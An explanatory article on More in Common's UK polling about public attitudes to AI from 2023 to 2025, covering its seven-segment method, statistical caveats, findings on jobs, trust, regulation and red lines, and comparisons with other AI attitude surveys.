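# More in Common's UK polling on public attitudes to AI, 2023–2025

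## More in Common, its polls and its seven segments

More in Common is a think tank and polling organisation that studies what people in seven democracies share and what divides them. Its British arm sorts the public into seven groups by values and outlook, and reports how each group thinks about current issues such as immigration, climate change and the cost of living. It took up artificial intelligence (AI) later and asked Britons about it only occasionally between 2023 and 2025, so its findings on the subject come from scattered polls and one undated web page.

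More in Common takes its name from the maiden speech of Jo Cox, the Labour MP whom a far-right extremist murdered in June 2016. She told Parliament that Britons "have far more in common than that which divides us". The organisation's *About us* page dates its beginnings to the aftermath of her death, without giving a year. A brochure for prospective clients (More in Common, 2023) gives 2016, while *Britain's Choice* (Juan-Torres, Dixon and Kimaram, 2020), the study that first divided the public into seven segments, gives 2017. Neither gives a separate date for the UK arm, but a UK team was at work by October 2020.

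Tim Dixon, a co-founder, is More in Common's global chief executive, and Luke Tryl is executive director of the UK arm. Tryl previously advised the Conservative minister Nicky Morgan and was director of strategy at Ofsted, the education inspectorate. According to More in Common's *Luke Tryl* profile, he oversaw the development of its in-house research agency. The agency is fairly new; as late as December 2022, an outside firm, Public First (2022), surveyed 2,001 adults for More in Common. More in Common's public archive of results, *Polling Tables*, begins in March 2023, a little over three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

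According to More in Common's *Funding* page, about two thirds of its UK arm's money comes from consultancy for businesses, campaign groups, charities, local government and non-profits, and the rest from institutional funders. In 2025 the UK arm had 80 paying organisations, none of which supplied more than a tenth of its income. Partners may help develop the questions for its public reports, but More in Common keeps the final say over research design and outputs. This matters for its AI polling because some of the organisations that pay for polls have a stake in the answers. Google DeepMind, a leading AI developer, is named as the client in two table titles from mid-2026.

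### How the polls work

The standard poll is an online survey of 2,000 to 3,000 adults in Great Britain (so not Northern Ireland), usually conducted over three or four days. Staff then weight the answers by age, gender, region, education, ethnicity and past vote, counting some respondents more and others less so that the sample matches the adult population. For example, if graduates make up 40 per cent of respondents but only 32 per cent of adults, each graduate counts as 0.8 of a person and each non-graduate as slightly more than one.

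Online surveys reach only people who are online, and those who rarely use the internet are probably also the least familiar with AI. Even after weighting for age and education, an online poll may therefore overstate how much the public as a whole uses AI.

More in Common belongs to the British Polling Council, an association of polling companies whose rules require members to publish their data tables. These spreadsheets give the results by group and the wording of each question, so readers can check whether a striking percentage came from a neutral question or a leading one. The tables must also disclose whether an outside organisation commissioned the poll.

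Every figure also has a margin of error, which is how far it may differ from the true one through sampling chance alone. For a share p among n respondents, the usual formula at 95 per cent confidence is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). If 2,000 people split evenly on a question, the margin is about 2.2 percentage points either way. The formula assumes a random sample of the population, which online panels don't provide, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

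More in Common also runs focus groups, which are guided discussions among a small number of people. It typically recruits participants from a single area, often one parliamentary constituency, and holds most of the discussions online. It markets focus groups partly on their speed and partly on their usefulness in designing surveys. Participants can also raise subjects that nobody thought to ask about. In Dudley, for instance, a man called Clive described colleagues who ate lunch together before Covid and now sit alone in their cars. A focus group may explain a poll result, but it can't show how common a view is because it includes only a few people from one place.

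### How answers become segments

The current segments date from *Shattered Britain*, which More in Common (2025) published in July 2025. *The Seven Segments of Britain*, More in Common's web page introducing them, describes research with over 20,000 people and dozens of focus groups. The 20,000 figure combines several polls, and the segments are based on the largest, a survey of 13,464 adults between 14 March and 7 April 2025.

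The process begins with questions about values. Some of the fourteen inputs More in Common lists are standard political measures: economic left-right position, authoritarian or libertarian leaning, trust in institutions and participation in politics. Several come from academic psychology. One set covers care, loyalty, authority, autonomy, equality and purity, and draws on Jonathan Haidt's theory of moral foundations, which holds that moral judgements rest on a few basic concerns. Questions about how to bring up children, an approach from Karen Stenner's work, measure an authoritarian disposition indirectly. Other inputs measure conspiracy thinking, populism, the "need for chaos" (roughly, the wish to see existing institutions torn down) and whether people think the country's problems have simple solutions.

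The analysts then use principal component analysis to reduce these answers to a smaller set of combined scores. If people who trust the courts also tend to trust the police and the BBC, for example, the three answers carry much the same information and a single score can replace them. Each respondent is then a point in a space whose dimensions are the combined scores.

Next comes k-means clustering, which does the sorting:

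1. The analyst chooses the number of groups, here seven, and the computer places seven provisional centres among the points.
2. It assigns each respondent to the nearest centre.
3. It moves each centre to the average position of the people assigned to it.
4. It repeats the assigning and moving until the groups settle.

The procedure tries to minimise the sum of squared distances between respondents and their group's centre, which produces groups whose members lie close to their own centre. A final step, gradient boosting classification, trains a statistical model on the sorted respondents to predict a person's segment from their answers. More in Common mentions this step only in a phrase, but such models are usually used to place people in later surveys into segments without running the clustering again.

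The table below gives the seven segments and their shares of the population. The last two columns apply the margin-of-error formula to an ordinary poll of 2,000 people, assuming respondents split evenly on the question.

| Segment | Share | Outlook | People in a poll of 2,000 | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive Activists | 12% | Politically engaged, focused on social justice and global issues, often unwilling to compromise | 240 | ±6 |
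| Incrementalist Left | 21% | Left of centre, trusting of experts, in favour of gradual reform and inclined to avoid conflict | 420 | ±5 |
| Established Liberals | 9% | Well off, trusting of institutions and convinced that the system broadly works | 180 | ±7 |
| Sceptical Scrollers | 10% | Disillusioned with institutions and more inclined to believe online influencers than mainstream media | 200 | ±7 |
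| Rooted Patriots | 20% | Patriotic and socially conservative, overlooked by politicians in their own view, but against tearing the system down | 400 | ±5 |
| Traditional Conservatives | 8% | Respectful of authority, believers in individual responsibility, sceptical of immigration and net zero | 160 | ±8 |
| Dissenting Disruptors | 20% | Frustrated, deeply distrustful of institutions and keen on radical change under a strong leader | 400 | ±5 |

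Comparisons between segments are less reliable when the segments are small. In a poll of 2,000 people, a gap between Traditional Conservatives and Established Liberals has to reach about 11 points before it is unlikely to be due to sampling chance. The large spring 2025 survey was much more reliable because it included around 1,080 Traditional Conservatives, which gave a margin of error of about 3 points for that segment.

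The segments can also look more natural than they are. K-means divides people into as many groups as the analyst chooses, whether or not there are gaps in the population, so it could have produced five groups or nine. Someone halfway between a Rooted Patriot and a Dissenting Disruptor still gets one label. Juan-Torres and colleagues, who used the same technique in 2020, cautioned that clustering finds associations and does not establish causes.

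None of the fourteen inputs is about technology, so the method does not directly build in differences between segments on AI, though it may do so indirectly. Trust in institutions is an input, and a segment formed partly from people with low trust will probably distrust the same institutions when the subject is AI. The sorting does not use demographic data, but More in Common found that 46 per cent of Sceptical Scrollers are under 35 and 30 per cent of Traditional Conservatives are over 75. Some of what looks like a difference in values between those two segments could therefore be a difference in age.

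### The older set of seven

Until 2025 More in Common used a different set of seven groups, from *Britain's Choice*. YouGov surveyed 10,385 adults for that study between 14 February and 9 March 2020, just before the first Covid lockdown. Its data scientists worked with More in Common's researchers to cluster respondents by their answers to 45 questions about core beliefs, group belonging and political behaviour. Juan-Torres and colleagues named the groups Progressive Activists (13 per cent of the population), Civic Pragmatists (13), Disengaged Battlers (12), Established Liberals (12), Loyal Nationals (17), Disengaged Traditionalists (18) and Backbone Conservatives (15).

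They expected the scheme to stay relevant for years because they thought core beliefs change little from one year to the next, and it lasted about five years. In a 2023 webinar, Tryl was still using it to break down voting intention from April to June that year. The reasons More in Common gave for replacing it included the pandemic, the cost-of-living crisis, the wars in Ukraine and Gaza, and changes in how people work, including the growth of AI. It also added attitudes to radical change and conspiracy thinking to the inputs.

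Two segment names were kept when the segments changed, which could mislead anyone comparing results over time. According to More in Common, the new Established Liberals narrowly voted Conservative in the 2024 general election, whereas Labour had a 13-point lead among the old Established Liberals. Both results are for the same election, so the difference comes entirely from the change in who belongs to the segment.

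Even Progressive Activists, the segment that changed least, took in some socially liberal members of three other groups. (More in Common describes the new version as slightly bigger, although the published shares are 13 per cent in 2020 and 12 per cent in 2025. Perhaps the old group had shrunk in the meantime.)

Elsewhere the old groups broke up. Many former Loyal Nationals, a patriotic group with a strong sense of threat, became Rooted Patriots if they wanted to preserve institutions and Dissenting Disruptors if they didn't. Backbone Conservatives spread across four of the new segments.

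So if a 2024 poll found Loyal Nationals worried about some technology, and a late-2025 poll found Rooted Patriots less worried, the polls wouldn't show whether opinion had changed or only the definition of the group. Comparing the segments properly would require classifying the same respondents under both schemes. National totals don't depend on the segments, so figures for all adults in 2023 and 2025 are comparable if the wording and sampling stay the same.

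### What the archive holds on AI

More in Common's archive for March 2023 to December 2025 has hundreds of tables, on subjects from voting intention to biscuits. None of the tables from 2023 or 2024 has AI in its title. The government held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, but the tables with fieldwork that week are about Conservative voting, Ukraine, general voting intention and, from 3 November, Israel and Palestine.

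A title is only a rough guide to a spreadsheet, however. Several early tables have names so general that they could include a question or two on AI, and anyone who wants to say that More in Common asked nothing on the subject before 2025 should check them first. These are the likeliest candidates, together with the 2025 tables whose titles point towards AI or automation:

| Fieldwork | Title in the archive | Relevance |
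|---|---|---|
| 8–10 March 2023 | March 2023 Polling Tables | General title, worth checking |
| 14–16 August 2023 | Voting intentions and topical issues | General title, worth checking |
| 1–4 September 2023 | Topical polling | General title, worth checking |
| 4–12 December 2023 | Voting intention and topical polling | General title, worth checking |
| 20–22 July 2024 | Topical Polling | General title, worth checking |
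| 24–27 January 2025 | "Computer says no" polling for the New Britain Project | Commissioned poll, no mention of AI in the title |
| 1–3 August 2025 | AI Chatbot Genders | First title with AI in it |
| 15–18 August 2025 | Robot-Human politicians (polling for Grayling Media) | Commissioned poll |

The archive also covers related subjects, such as smartphones, digital identity cards and the Online Safety Act, but a view on children's phones is weak evidence of a view on AI. After August 2025, no title mentions AI until 2026, when tables appear on Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI (January), and on "AI threat perception" (September).

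The fullest account of what Britons told More in Common about AI is a web page, *Britons' attitudes towards technology*, which has no publication date, sample size or fieldwork dates. It uses the new segments, so it can't be older than *Shattered Britain*, and it refers to a recent backlash over the Online Safety Act, which suggests the second half of 2025 or later. It isn't in the archive under any recognisable title, and without a matching table readers can't check the wording behind its percentages or work out their margins of error.

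## What the national polls found on AI risks, jobs, regulation and public services

Two other web pages suggest where *Britons' attitudes towards technology* came from. More in Common's *The New Britain Project*, which collects its work with the think tank of that name, includes the technology research, so the think tank was apparently a partner in it. Labour Digital's *What Britain Thinks About Tech* is an invitation to a panel discussion in the Houses of Parliament on Wednesday 4 March, a date that fits 2026. Labour Digital, a group that promotes discussion of technology in the Labour Party, had worked with More in Common and the New Britain Project on a large opinion poll before the event. The topics on the invitation closely match the findings on the technology page: everyday benefits, the NHS as the top priority for digital progress, children's safety online, the pace of change and differences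 between places.

This is probably the same research, though neither organisation confirms it. If so, the fieldwork took place between August 2025 and early March 2026. The August date is inferred from the backlash over the Online Safety Act, which requires platforms to protect children from harmful material and introduced age checks in July 2025. More in Common's fullest results on AI may therefore come from the first weeks of 2026. More in Common doesn't say who paid for the research.

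A Labour audience would also explain why More in Common mixes its findings with political advice. For example, it calls modernising public services "an easy way for the government to win over the public", which is a judgement about strategy, not a poll finding.

### Everyday technology and AI

Most Britons think technology has improved the way they shop (65 per cent), get their news (61 per cent) and deal with bills and banking (60 per cent). More in Common calls these majorities overwhelming, although more than a third of respondents didn't give the positive answer on each question. Fewer people (41 per cent) saw a positive effect on taking part in social and community life, while 11 per cent saw a negative one. The other 48 per cent presumably saw no effect or had no opinion. Britons, especially young people, were also far more likely to say that technology makes them feel connected to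 others than lonely.

These findings are about technology in general. On AI itself, More in Common reports that Gen Z (people born from about 1997) are twice as likely as the rest of the public to use it to learn, create, write or get emotional support. Without the underlying percentages, that could mean 60 per cent against 30, or 10 against 5. Older people use AI little or not at all, and are more suspicious of it. More in Common thinks their suspicion explains their low use, and that low use may in turn make them more suspicious. That's plausible, but retired people also have no job or coursework to use AI for, and a single survey can't separate these explanations.

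None of the national percentages that More in Common published with this research is specifically about AI. Its overall conclusion that the public is positive about new technologies is based on figures about online shopping, news and banking, which makes it a weaker guide to attitudes to AI. Someone may be glad to pay bills by phone and still object if the bank's AI turns down their mortgage application. The views on AI that More in Common did report were more guarded than those on technology in general.

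### The red lines

More in Common uses the term "red lines" for applications of AI that most of the public rejects. For example, Britons are positive about AI helping doctors make diagnoses or helping the military identify targets, but not about AI being the only point of contact for medical advice or deciding whether a drone should use lethal force.

Each pair stays within one field, so people seem to object to AI making decisions without a human, rather than simply to AI in medicine or war. The military pair is more surprising, since identifying a target is already a large part of deciding whom to attack.

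More in Common describes the red lines as covering both AI that makes significant decisions about people and AI that replaces people entirely. Many proposals for AI in government involve only one of these. For example, a benefits office could let software decide claims while keeping all its staff to answer the phones, and a GP surgery could replace its receptionist with a chatbot that doesn't make decisions about treatment. The published results don't show which of the two would bother people more.

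It is also hard to tell how firm the red lines are, because opposition of 55 per cent and opposition of 90 per cent would both count as one. The wording probably matters a good deal too. "The sole point of contact" means a patient can't reach a human at all, and people might be more relaxed about a chatbot that passes them to a nurse on request. More in Common reports nothing on cases that formally keep a human in charge, such as an official who has thirty seconds to approve each of the software's recommendations.

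### Jobs and control at work

When a workplace adopts new technology, a third of Britons would give employers the biggest say in how that happens, and a quarter would give it to workers and trade unions. According to More in Common, people are wary of letting either the government or technology companies take charge of automation at work.

People do want the government to deal with the consequences of automation. Creating jobs and protecting people from job losses through automation are both among the public's main priorities for technology, and people think the government has made too little progress on the second. A voter can think that ministers shouldn't decide whether a warehouse buys robots and still expect them to help the workers who lose their jobs. That help could range from retraining to a tax on automation, and More in Common doesn't report which kind people had in mind.

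The results don't show how worried people are about their own jobs. Someone who ranks protection from job losses highly cares about the problem, but may think the losses are certain or only possible. More in Common gives no figure for how many people expect AI to replace them.

### Trust and public services

People most trust the NHS, scientists, schools and universities to introduce new technologies in the public's interest. They are more sceptical of the government, large technology companies and social media platforms. More in Common links the trust in public services to people's regular contact with them, through doctor's appointments, prescriptions and children's homework. It also says economic growth is a less persuasive argument for AI because growth is more remote from daily life.

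One explanation for these results is that people extend to technology whatever trust they already have. This is simpler than explaining them by regular contact, which may account for the results for the NHS and schools but not for scientists, whom most people rarely meet. The differences between parties also fit this explanation. Labour voters are more trusting of institutions generally, while supporters of Reform UK, the right-wing populist party led by Nigel Farage, are less trusting of every institution, especially universities, the communications regulator Ofcom and the EU, which they already distrusted for reasons other than technology.

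The NHS is part of the state, so people who distrust "the government" with technology are probably thinking of ministers and Whitehall departments. Patients might accept a new AI tool more readily if their hospital introduced it than if a minister did. But the NHS buys much of its software from private companies, and the results don't show whether people would still trust the NHS if one of those companies had a prominent role.

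People want fairly modest changes to digital health services. Half of the public already go online to book a GP appointment or pay council tax. Three in ten think the most beneficial changes would be access to their full NHS records and simpler booking of NHS and GP appointments, online or through the NHS app. Neither change requires AI, so this is evidence of demand for better websites and apps more than for AI in the health service.

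### Pace, priorities and regulation

A majority of Britons say technological change is happening too fast, and Conservative and Reform voters are especially likely to say so. The majority combines people who answered "a little" and "much" too fast, and More in Common doesn't give the split. Those who answered "a little" may only want more help with new apps, while those who answered "much" might support restrictions. People in either group can like technology they already use, such as online banking, and still dread having to learn more.

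The list of priorities is the closest the research comes to covering regulation. Voters of all parties put protecting children from harm online first. Stopping new forms of fraud, making the NHS more efficient and the two aims on jobs also rank near the top.

More in Common concludes that the public will support well-intentioned efforts to protect children, despite the backlash over the Online Safety Act. But critics of the Act mostly shared its aim and objected to its methods, particularly age checks that require people to hand over personal information. Polling on the importance of child safety can't measure how much inconvenience or loss of privacy people would accept for it.

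Developing "world-leading AI" ranks lower, and people think the country's leaders have given it too much attention. This is probably the most awkward finding for a government that wants to promote AI, but people can give an aim low priority without opposing it. If respondents picked a few aims from a list rather than rating each one separately, an aim that most people mildly supported could still rank near the bottom.

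### Four types and a constituency map

More in Common also sorts attitudes to technology into four types, which are separate from its seven segments. Each type corresponds to a different combination of answers to two yes-or-no questions: does technology do more good than harm, and should it spread further? The table shows each type's answers and the constituencies More in Common gives as examples.

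| | Spread it further | Don't spread it further |
|---|---|---|
| More good than harm | Hopeful futurists: Battersea, Birmingham Ladywood, Cambridge | Wait-and-see-ers: Ely and East Cambridgeshire, North Cotswolds, East Surrey |
| Doubtful or more harm than good | Qualified optimists: Barrow and Furness, Bolton West, Halifax | The tech-wary: Merthyr Tydfil, North East Fife, Clacton |

The types in the bottom row fit together less well than those in the top row. The tech-wary think technology does more harm than good, whereas qualified optimists are unsure of its benefits but still want more of it. The descriptions of the types mention AI only as an example of a technology that qualified optimists may not fully understand. More in Common doesn't give each type's share of the population.

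On the map, cities, especially London, are optimistic, while rural and post-industrial areas and most of Wales and Scotland are more sceptical. Barrow, Bolton West and Halifax don't fit this pattern perfectly, since they have long industrial histories but are on the side that wants more technology.

More in Common doesn't explain how it made the local estimates. The poll that Labour Digital describes included an MRP model (short for multilevel regression and post-stratification) with estimates for every Labour MP, and this is probably the source of the map. An ordinary poll can't produce one, because 2,000 respondents spread over the 632 constituencies in Great Britain come to about three in each. MRP gets round this by borrowing information from similar people elsewhere:

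1. Researchers survey a national sample, usually a large one.
2. They fit a model that predicts a person's answer from characteristics such as age, education and past vote, along with facts about the constituency. The model allows for differences between places, but where there are few respondents it pulls the estimate towards the general pattern.
3. They use census and other data to work out how many people of each kind live in each constituency.
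4. They average the predictions, counting each kind of person in proportion to their numbers.

The estimate for constituency c is Σ N(j,c) × p(j,c) / Σ N(j,c), summed over all types of people, where N(j,c) is the number of people of type j in the constituency and p(j,c) is the share of them that the model predicts will answer yes. Suppose, with invented figures, that 70 per cent of young graduates and 40 per cent of older non-graduates want technology to spread further. The estimate would be 55 per cent in a constituency divided equally between the two groups, and 43 per cent in a constituency with nine older non-graduates for every young graduate.

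The estimates therefore partly reflect who lives in each area. They can miss local causes that aren't in the model, such as the submarine shipyard that dominates employment in Barrow.

It's also unclear how More in Common chose a single label for each constituency. Opinion on national questions often leans the same way almost everywhere. IPPR's *A mandate to deliver*, for example, used an MRP poll from the week of the 2024 general election and found that in 99 per cent of Labour constituencies more people supported than opposed extra borrowing for investment. If More in Common had labelled each seat by its most common answers, there would probably be few tech-wary seats, because the country is positive about technology overall. The labels more likely describe how a seat compares with the average, in which case most people in Clacton may still think technology does more good than harm.

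In 2024, Labour won all six example seats in the "spread it further" column but only one of the other six. That may be a real pattern, or More in Common may have picked examples to suit Labour MPs.

### Catastrophic risk and AI laws

None of these findings concerns the possibility that AI could cause a catastrophe. The closest is the question about lethal drones, but it covers how much armed forces should delegate to a machine, not whether people could lose control of AI altogether. YouGov's *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human life ...* (2026) asked directly whether human extinction from AI was a realistic prospect.

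More in Common also doesn't report public views on specific AI laws, such as compulsory safety tests before a company releases a model, licences for developers or labels on AI-generated images. Its findings on trust and the pace of change suggest that some of these might be popular, but people who think change is too fast don't necessarily want Parliament to slow it down, particularly if they also distrust the government.

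The two August 2025 polls with AI or robots in their titles don't fill the gap. Going by those titles, one was about the gender of AI chatbots and the other, for Grayling Media, compared robot politicians with human ones.

More in Common made a more serious attempt on 11–15 September 2026, with a poll titled "AI threat perception". Its archive entry gives no figures, and the "threat" in the title could be unemployment, fraud or human extinction. The timing would also complicate any comparison with 2025. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared around then, after a week of prominent warnings about AI, so some of the worry More in Common recorded may have been a reaction to the news.

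## How the seven segments differ on AI

More in Common also describes how each segment sees technology, without giving percentages and often by ranking one segment against the others. The table below has gaps because these descriptions don't cover the same points for every segment.

| Segment | Use | Trust | Faster adoption | Main worry or priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive Activists | Confident with technology, but much less likely to use AI regularly than the Incrementalist Left or Established Liberals | Low in both government and big business | Not reported | How government and big business use technology |
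| Incrementalist Left | Tech-savvy, at ease with online shopping and government services | Not reported | Among the keenest | Easier public services, with protection for children and against fraud |
| Established Liberals | The most tech-savvy, using AI at home and at work | High in both government services and companies | As fast as possible | None reported |
| Sceptical Scrollers | Online more than average, AI use not reported | Not reported | Hesitant | Loneliness and isolation |
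| Rooted Patriots | Not reported | Low in both government and big business | No strong view | Easier public services, saving money, protection for children and against fraud |
| Traditional Conservatives | Not reported | Low, but they prefer large companies to the state | Warm where it helps business and growth | Keeping personal costs low |
| Dissenting Disruptors | Not reported | Low in government, all public services and companies | Would put preventing harm first | Child safety |

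Progressive Activists trust government and big business with technology about as little as the three right-leaning segments do, including Dissenting Disruptors, the segment furthest from them politically. They are also the second most likely segment, after Established Liberals, to call themselves tech-savvy, so unfamiliarity with technology probably doesn't explain their low use of AI. Some may avoid it on principle, though More in Common doesn't report their reasons.

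Established Liberals come closest to the government's agenda on technology and growth, but they are only 9 per cent of the population. They and the Incrementalist Left, the other enthusiastic segment, together make up 30 per cent. Dissenting Disruptors, who make up 20 per cent, distrust even the public services that Britons as a whole trust most with new technology.

Confidence in the system separates the segments better than left-right politics does. According to More in Common's *Shattered Britain* (2025), Progressive Activists and Dissenting Disruptors both think the system is rigged, whereas Established Liberals think it broadly works. But the two distrustful segments would probably want different remedies. Progressive Activists trust experts and worry about the power of billionaires, so a strong independent regulator might reassure them, while Dissenting Disruptors would probably distrust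 the regulator too.

Progressive Activists show the same distrust on climate change. *The Seven British Segments*, a guide to the same segments by the climate communication charity Climate Outreach, reports that 70 per cent of them would not trust a politician on the subject and 62 per cent would not trust an energy executive, the highest figures for any segment. Only 37 per cent of Established Liberals distrust politicians on climate. Progressive Activists' suspicion of how the powerful use technology is probably part of a wider outlook, and may have little to do with AI.

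### Traditional Conservatives and large companies

More in Common gives two accounts of Traditional Conservatives that seem to conflict. It groups them with the segments that have little trust in how big business uses technology, but also calls them the segment most likely to trust large companies with new technology "instead of the government or public services".

The accounts are consistent if the second describes a preference for companies over the government. In an invented example, 30 per cent of Traditional Conservatives might trust large companies with new technology and 15 per cent might trust the government, compared with 50 and 55 per cent of Established Liberals. Traditional Conservatives would then trust companies less than Established Liberals do, but would be more likely to choose them over the government. That would suit a segment that believes in individual responsibility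 and worries about waste in public spending.

More in Common's phrase "instead of" suggests that Traditional Conservatives trust companies more than they trust the government, rather than more than other segments trust companies. The second reading would be hard to reconcile with its description of Established Liberals, who it says have high trust in the market and would happily see more technology in private hands, but only the data tables could settle the question. If the first reading is right, a technology company that counted on Traditional Conservatives as allies might find that they only disliked it less than the government.

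### How much the segments explain

More in Common says the segments can "partly" explain attitudes to emerging technologies, which could mean they explain a lot or very little. For a yes-or-no question, the share of the variation that segments account for is Σ w(s) × (p(s) − p)² / p(1 − p), where w(s) is segment s's share of the population, p(s) is the proportion of that segment answering yes and p is the national proportion.

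Suppose, again with invented figures, that support for faster adoption is 70 per cent among Established Liberals, 60 among the Incrementalist Left, 50 among Traditional Conservatives, 45 among both Sceptical Scrollers and Rooted Patriots, 40 among Progressive Activists and 30 among Dissenting Disruptors. The gap between top and bottom is 40 points, but the segments would account for only about 6 per cent of the variation in support. The rest would be disagreement among people in the same segment.

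Education and income, like age, may account for some of the differences between segments. More in Common found that Established Liberals and Traditional Conservatives have the highest personal incomes, and that graduates are over-represented in the three socially liberal segments. An Established Liberal may like AI because it's useful in a well-paid office job, regardless of their values.

Progressive Activists are the best evidence that the segments help explain AI use beyond age and education. They use AI less regularly than the Incrementalist Left, whose median member is in their mid-forties, even though young people use AI more and Progressive Activists tend to be both young and well educated, which would suggest heavy use. A proper test would still need to compare people of the same age, education and income across segments.

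Sample size matters as well. The margin of error for a gap between two segments is larger than for either segment alone, because chance affects both figures:

1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

The 11-point threshold mentioned earlier assumes 160 Traditional Conservatives and 180 Established Liberals, with opinion evenly split in each group. An 8-point gap, such as 54 per cent against 46, would therefore be weak evidence of a difference. Weighting makes the estimates less precise, and if it increased their variance by 30 per cent, the threshold would rise to about 12 points. The constituency map suggests that the technology research may have had a larger sample. With 10,000 respondents, the threshold would fall to about 5 points before allowing for weighting.

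The seven segments also form 21 pairs, so even if all seven held identical views, an average of about one pair per question would appear to differ at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

The findings on AI describe segments as "second most likely" or "much less likely" to hold a view, so readers have to guess at the size of the gaps. The size matters because small gaps may be chance. On climate change, Climate Outreach reports that 85 per cent of Progressive Activists are worried, compared with 76 per cent of the Incrementalist Left, 73 per cent of Established Liberals and 58 per cent of Sceptical Scrollers. The 3-point gap between second and third place could easily be chance, but the 27-point gap between Progressive Activists and Sceptical Scrollers almost certainly isn't.

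### Dividing the public by political values

A simpler approach is to place people on a few political scales. *Artificial intelligence* (Sippy, Margetts and colleagues, 2025), a chapter of the 42nd British Social Attitudes report, uses two scales, one from left to right on economic questions and the other from libertarian to authoritarian. It compares the third of respondents at each end of each scale, around 1,080 people in each group. More in Common uses similar scales but combines them with a dozen other inputs.

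Respondents rated eight uses of AI for how beneficial they were and how much concern they caused. The researchers subtracted each person's concern score from their benefit score, giving a net score between −3 and +3. The averages were:

| Use of AI | Left | Right | Libertarian | Authoritarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing cancer risk | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Facial recognition in policing | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
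| Large language models | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Assessing loan repayment risk | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Robotic care assistants | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| Deciding welfare eligibility | −0.6 | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.2 |
| Mental health chatbots | −0.7 | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| Driverless cars | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.4 | −0.9 |

People on the right were at least as positive as people on the left about every use. The largest gaps were over policing and welfare, where the state uses AI to make judgements about people. The two sides disagreed mostly about risks. For example, 36 per cent of the left and 35 per cent of the right thought mental health chatbots were beneficial, but 68 per cent of the left were concerned about them, compared with 59 per cent of the right. On facial recognition, 63 per cent of the left and 45 per cent of the right worried about false accusations.

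These results seem at odds with the low trust that More in Common found in its right-leaning segments. This may be partly because the questions differ, since someone can think facial recognition is useful and still distrust the government that runs it. "Right" also means different things in the two studies. Rooted Patriots are socially conservative but favour government intervention in the economy, so many of them would probably fall outside the right-wing third of an economic scale.

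Regulation divided people much less. Sippy and colleagues asked what would make people more comfortable with AI, and 76 per cent of the left and 70 per cent of the right chose laws that ban some uses and guide the rest, as did 77 per cent of libertarians and 67 per cent of authoritarians. Someone who would dislike AI under any law might not choose this option, so the question doesn't quite measure support for regulation. The small political differences remained after the researchers controlled for age, education, income, ethnicity and digital skills. Basic digital skills and a higher household income were stronger predictors, each associated with about 70 per cent higher odds of choosing laws.

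As a rough benchmark, political scales and personal characteristics together explained 16 per cent of the variation in the study's net scores for facial recognition, 9 per cent for welfare decisions and only 1 per cent for mental health chatbots. More in Common's segments might explain more because they also draw on institutional trust and belief in conspiracies, but More in Common hasn't published a comparable figure.

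### Dividing the public by views on AI

Another option is to group people by their views on AI. Stone (2026), in *The UK AI Compass*, a report from the research organisation Diffusion, sorted people by how concerned or excited they were about AI, who they expected to benefit, whether they thought change was too fast and who they trusted. YouGov surveyed 2,911 UK adults between 27 November and 19 December 2025, including extra Black and Asian respondents and extra voters from marginal constituencies.

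The method was latent class analysis, which assumes that the population contains a number of hidden groups, each with its own probability of giving each answer. A computer estimates those probabilities and the size of each group, then works out which group each respondent most likely belongs to. The result was six "mindsets":

| Mindset | Share | Concerned about AI | Have used AI | Trust government to control AI | Want strong laws |
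|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market Optimists | 16.3% | 27% | 81% | 41% | 69% |
| Hopeful Regulators | 12.8% | 46% | 83% | 38% | 74% |
| Pragmatic Sceptics | 16.3% | 81% | 82% | 10% | 94% |
| Uncertain Middle | 11.1% | 62% | 44% | 17% | 73% |
| Alarmed Populists | 19.5% | 97% | 52% | 3% | 96% |
| Disengaged Traditionalists | 24.1% | 83% | 31% | 10% | 90% |

Among the three mindsets with the most experience of AI, the share who are concerned ranges from 27 to 81 per cent. Pragmatic Sceptics, who are mostly middle class and well educated, somewhat resemble Progressive Activists in that both are comfortable with technology but distrust the people in charge of it. The resemblance is only suggestive, because nobody has published a survey that sorts the same respondents into both the mindsets and the seven segments.

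A scheme based on general values can separate people who hold nearly the same view of AI. The clearest example is the Alarmed Populists, of whom 28 per cent intend to vote Green and 25 per cent Reform UK. More in Common's method would probably put many of the Green voters among Progressive Activists and many of the Reform voters among Dissenting Disruptors, at opposite ends of the table.

Stone argues that the mindsets predict policy views, voting and responses to political messages better than any single demographic characteristic. Concern about AI helped to define the groups, so it is less impressive that they predict views on AI. Voting is a better test, and 40 per cent of Pragmatic Sceptics intended to vote Green while 40 per cent of Disengaged Traditionalists intended to vote Reform. Age must account for some of that, as two thirds of Disengaged Traditionalists are 55 or over. The number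 of groups was partly a matter of judgement, since Stone carried over a structure from an earlier study in California and split one of its groups to separate uncertain people from disengaged ones.

Weighting also made the survey less precise. A random sample of 2,911 would have a margin of error of about 1.8 points, but Stone gives 2.7 after weighting, the same as for a random sample of about 1,300. The same loss of precision would raise the 11-point threshold for Traditional Conservatives and Established Liberals to about 16. That is probably too high for an ordinary More in Common poll, which doesn't deliberately over-represent particular groups.

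General segments largely avoid the circularity in Stone's mindsets because they aren't based on opinions about AI. Researchers can also use the same segments for climate, immigration and AI, and see whether a view is specific to one subject. The segments should go out of date more slowly too, because using a new chatbot for a month could change someone's opinion of AI but probably not their moral outlook.

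Each segment may contain people who disagree sharply about AI, so someone designing a campaign for AI regulation would learn more from Stone's mindsets. More in Common's segments would be more useful to a party strategist who wants to know how voters whose main concern is immigration would react to an AI policy.

### Chatbots take the segment quiz

For *The seven segments and AI*, More in Common staff gave the free versions of five chatbots the quiz that assigns people to segments. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini came out as Progressive Activists, while Anthropic's Claude, xAI's Grok and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek came out as Incrementalist Left. These two segments make up only a third of the British public.

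More in Common thinks chatbots tend to sound centre-left mainly because developers tune them to be polite and avoid trouble. The safest answer to a statement such as "compassion is the most crucial virtue" is usually a centre-left one. More in Common also says that companies want to avoid lawsuits and that the engineers' own politics may play a part.

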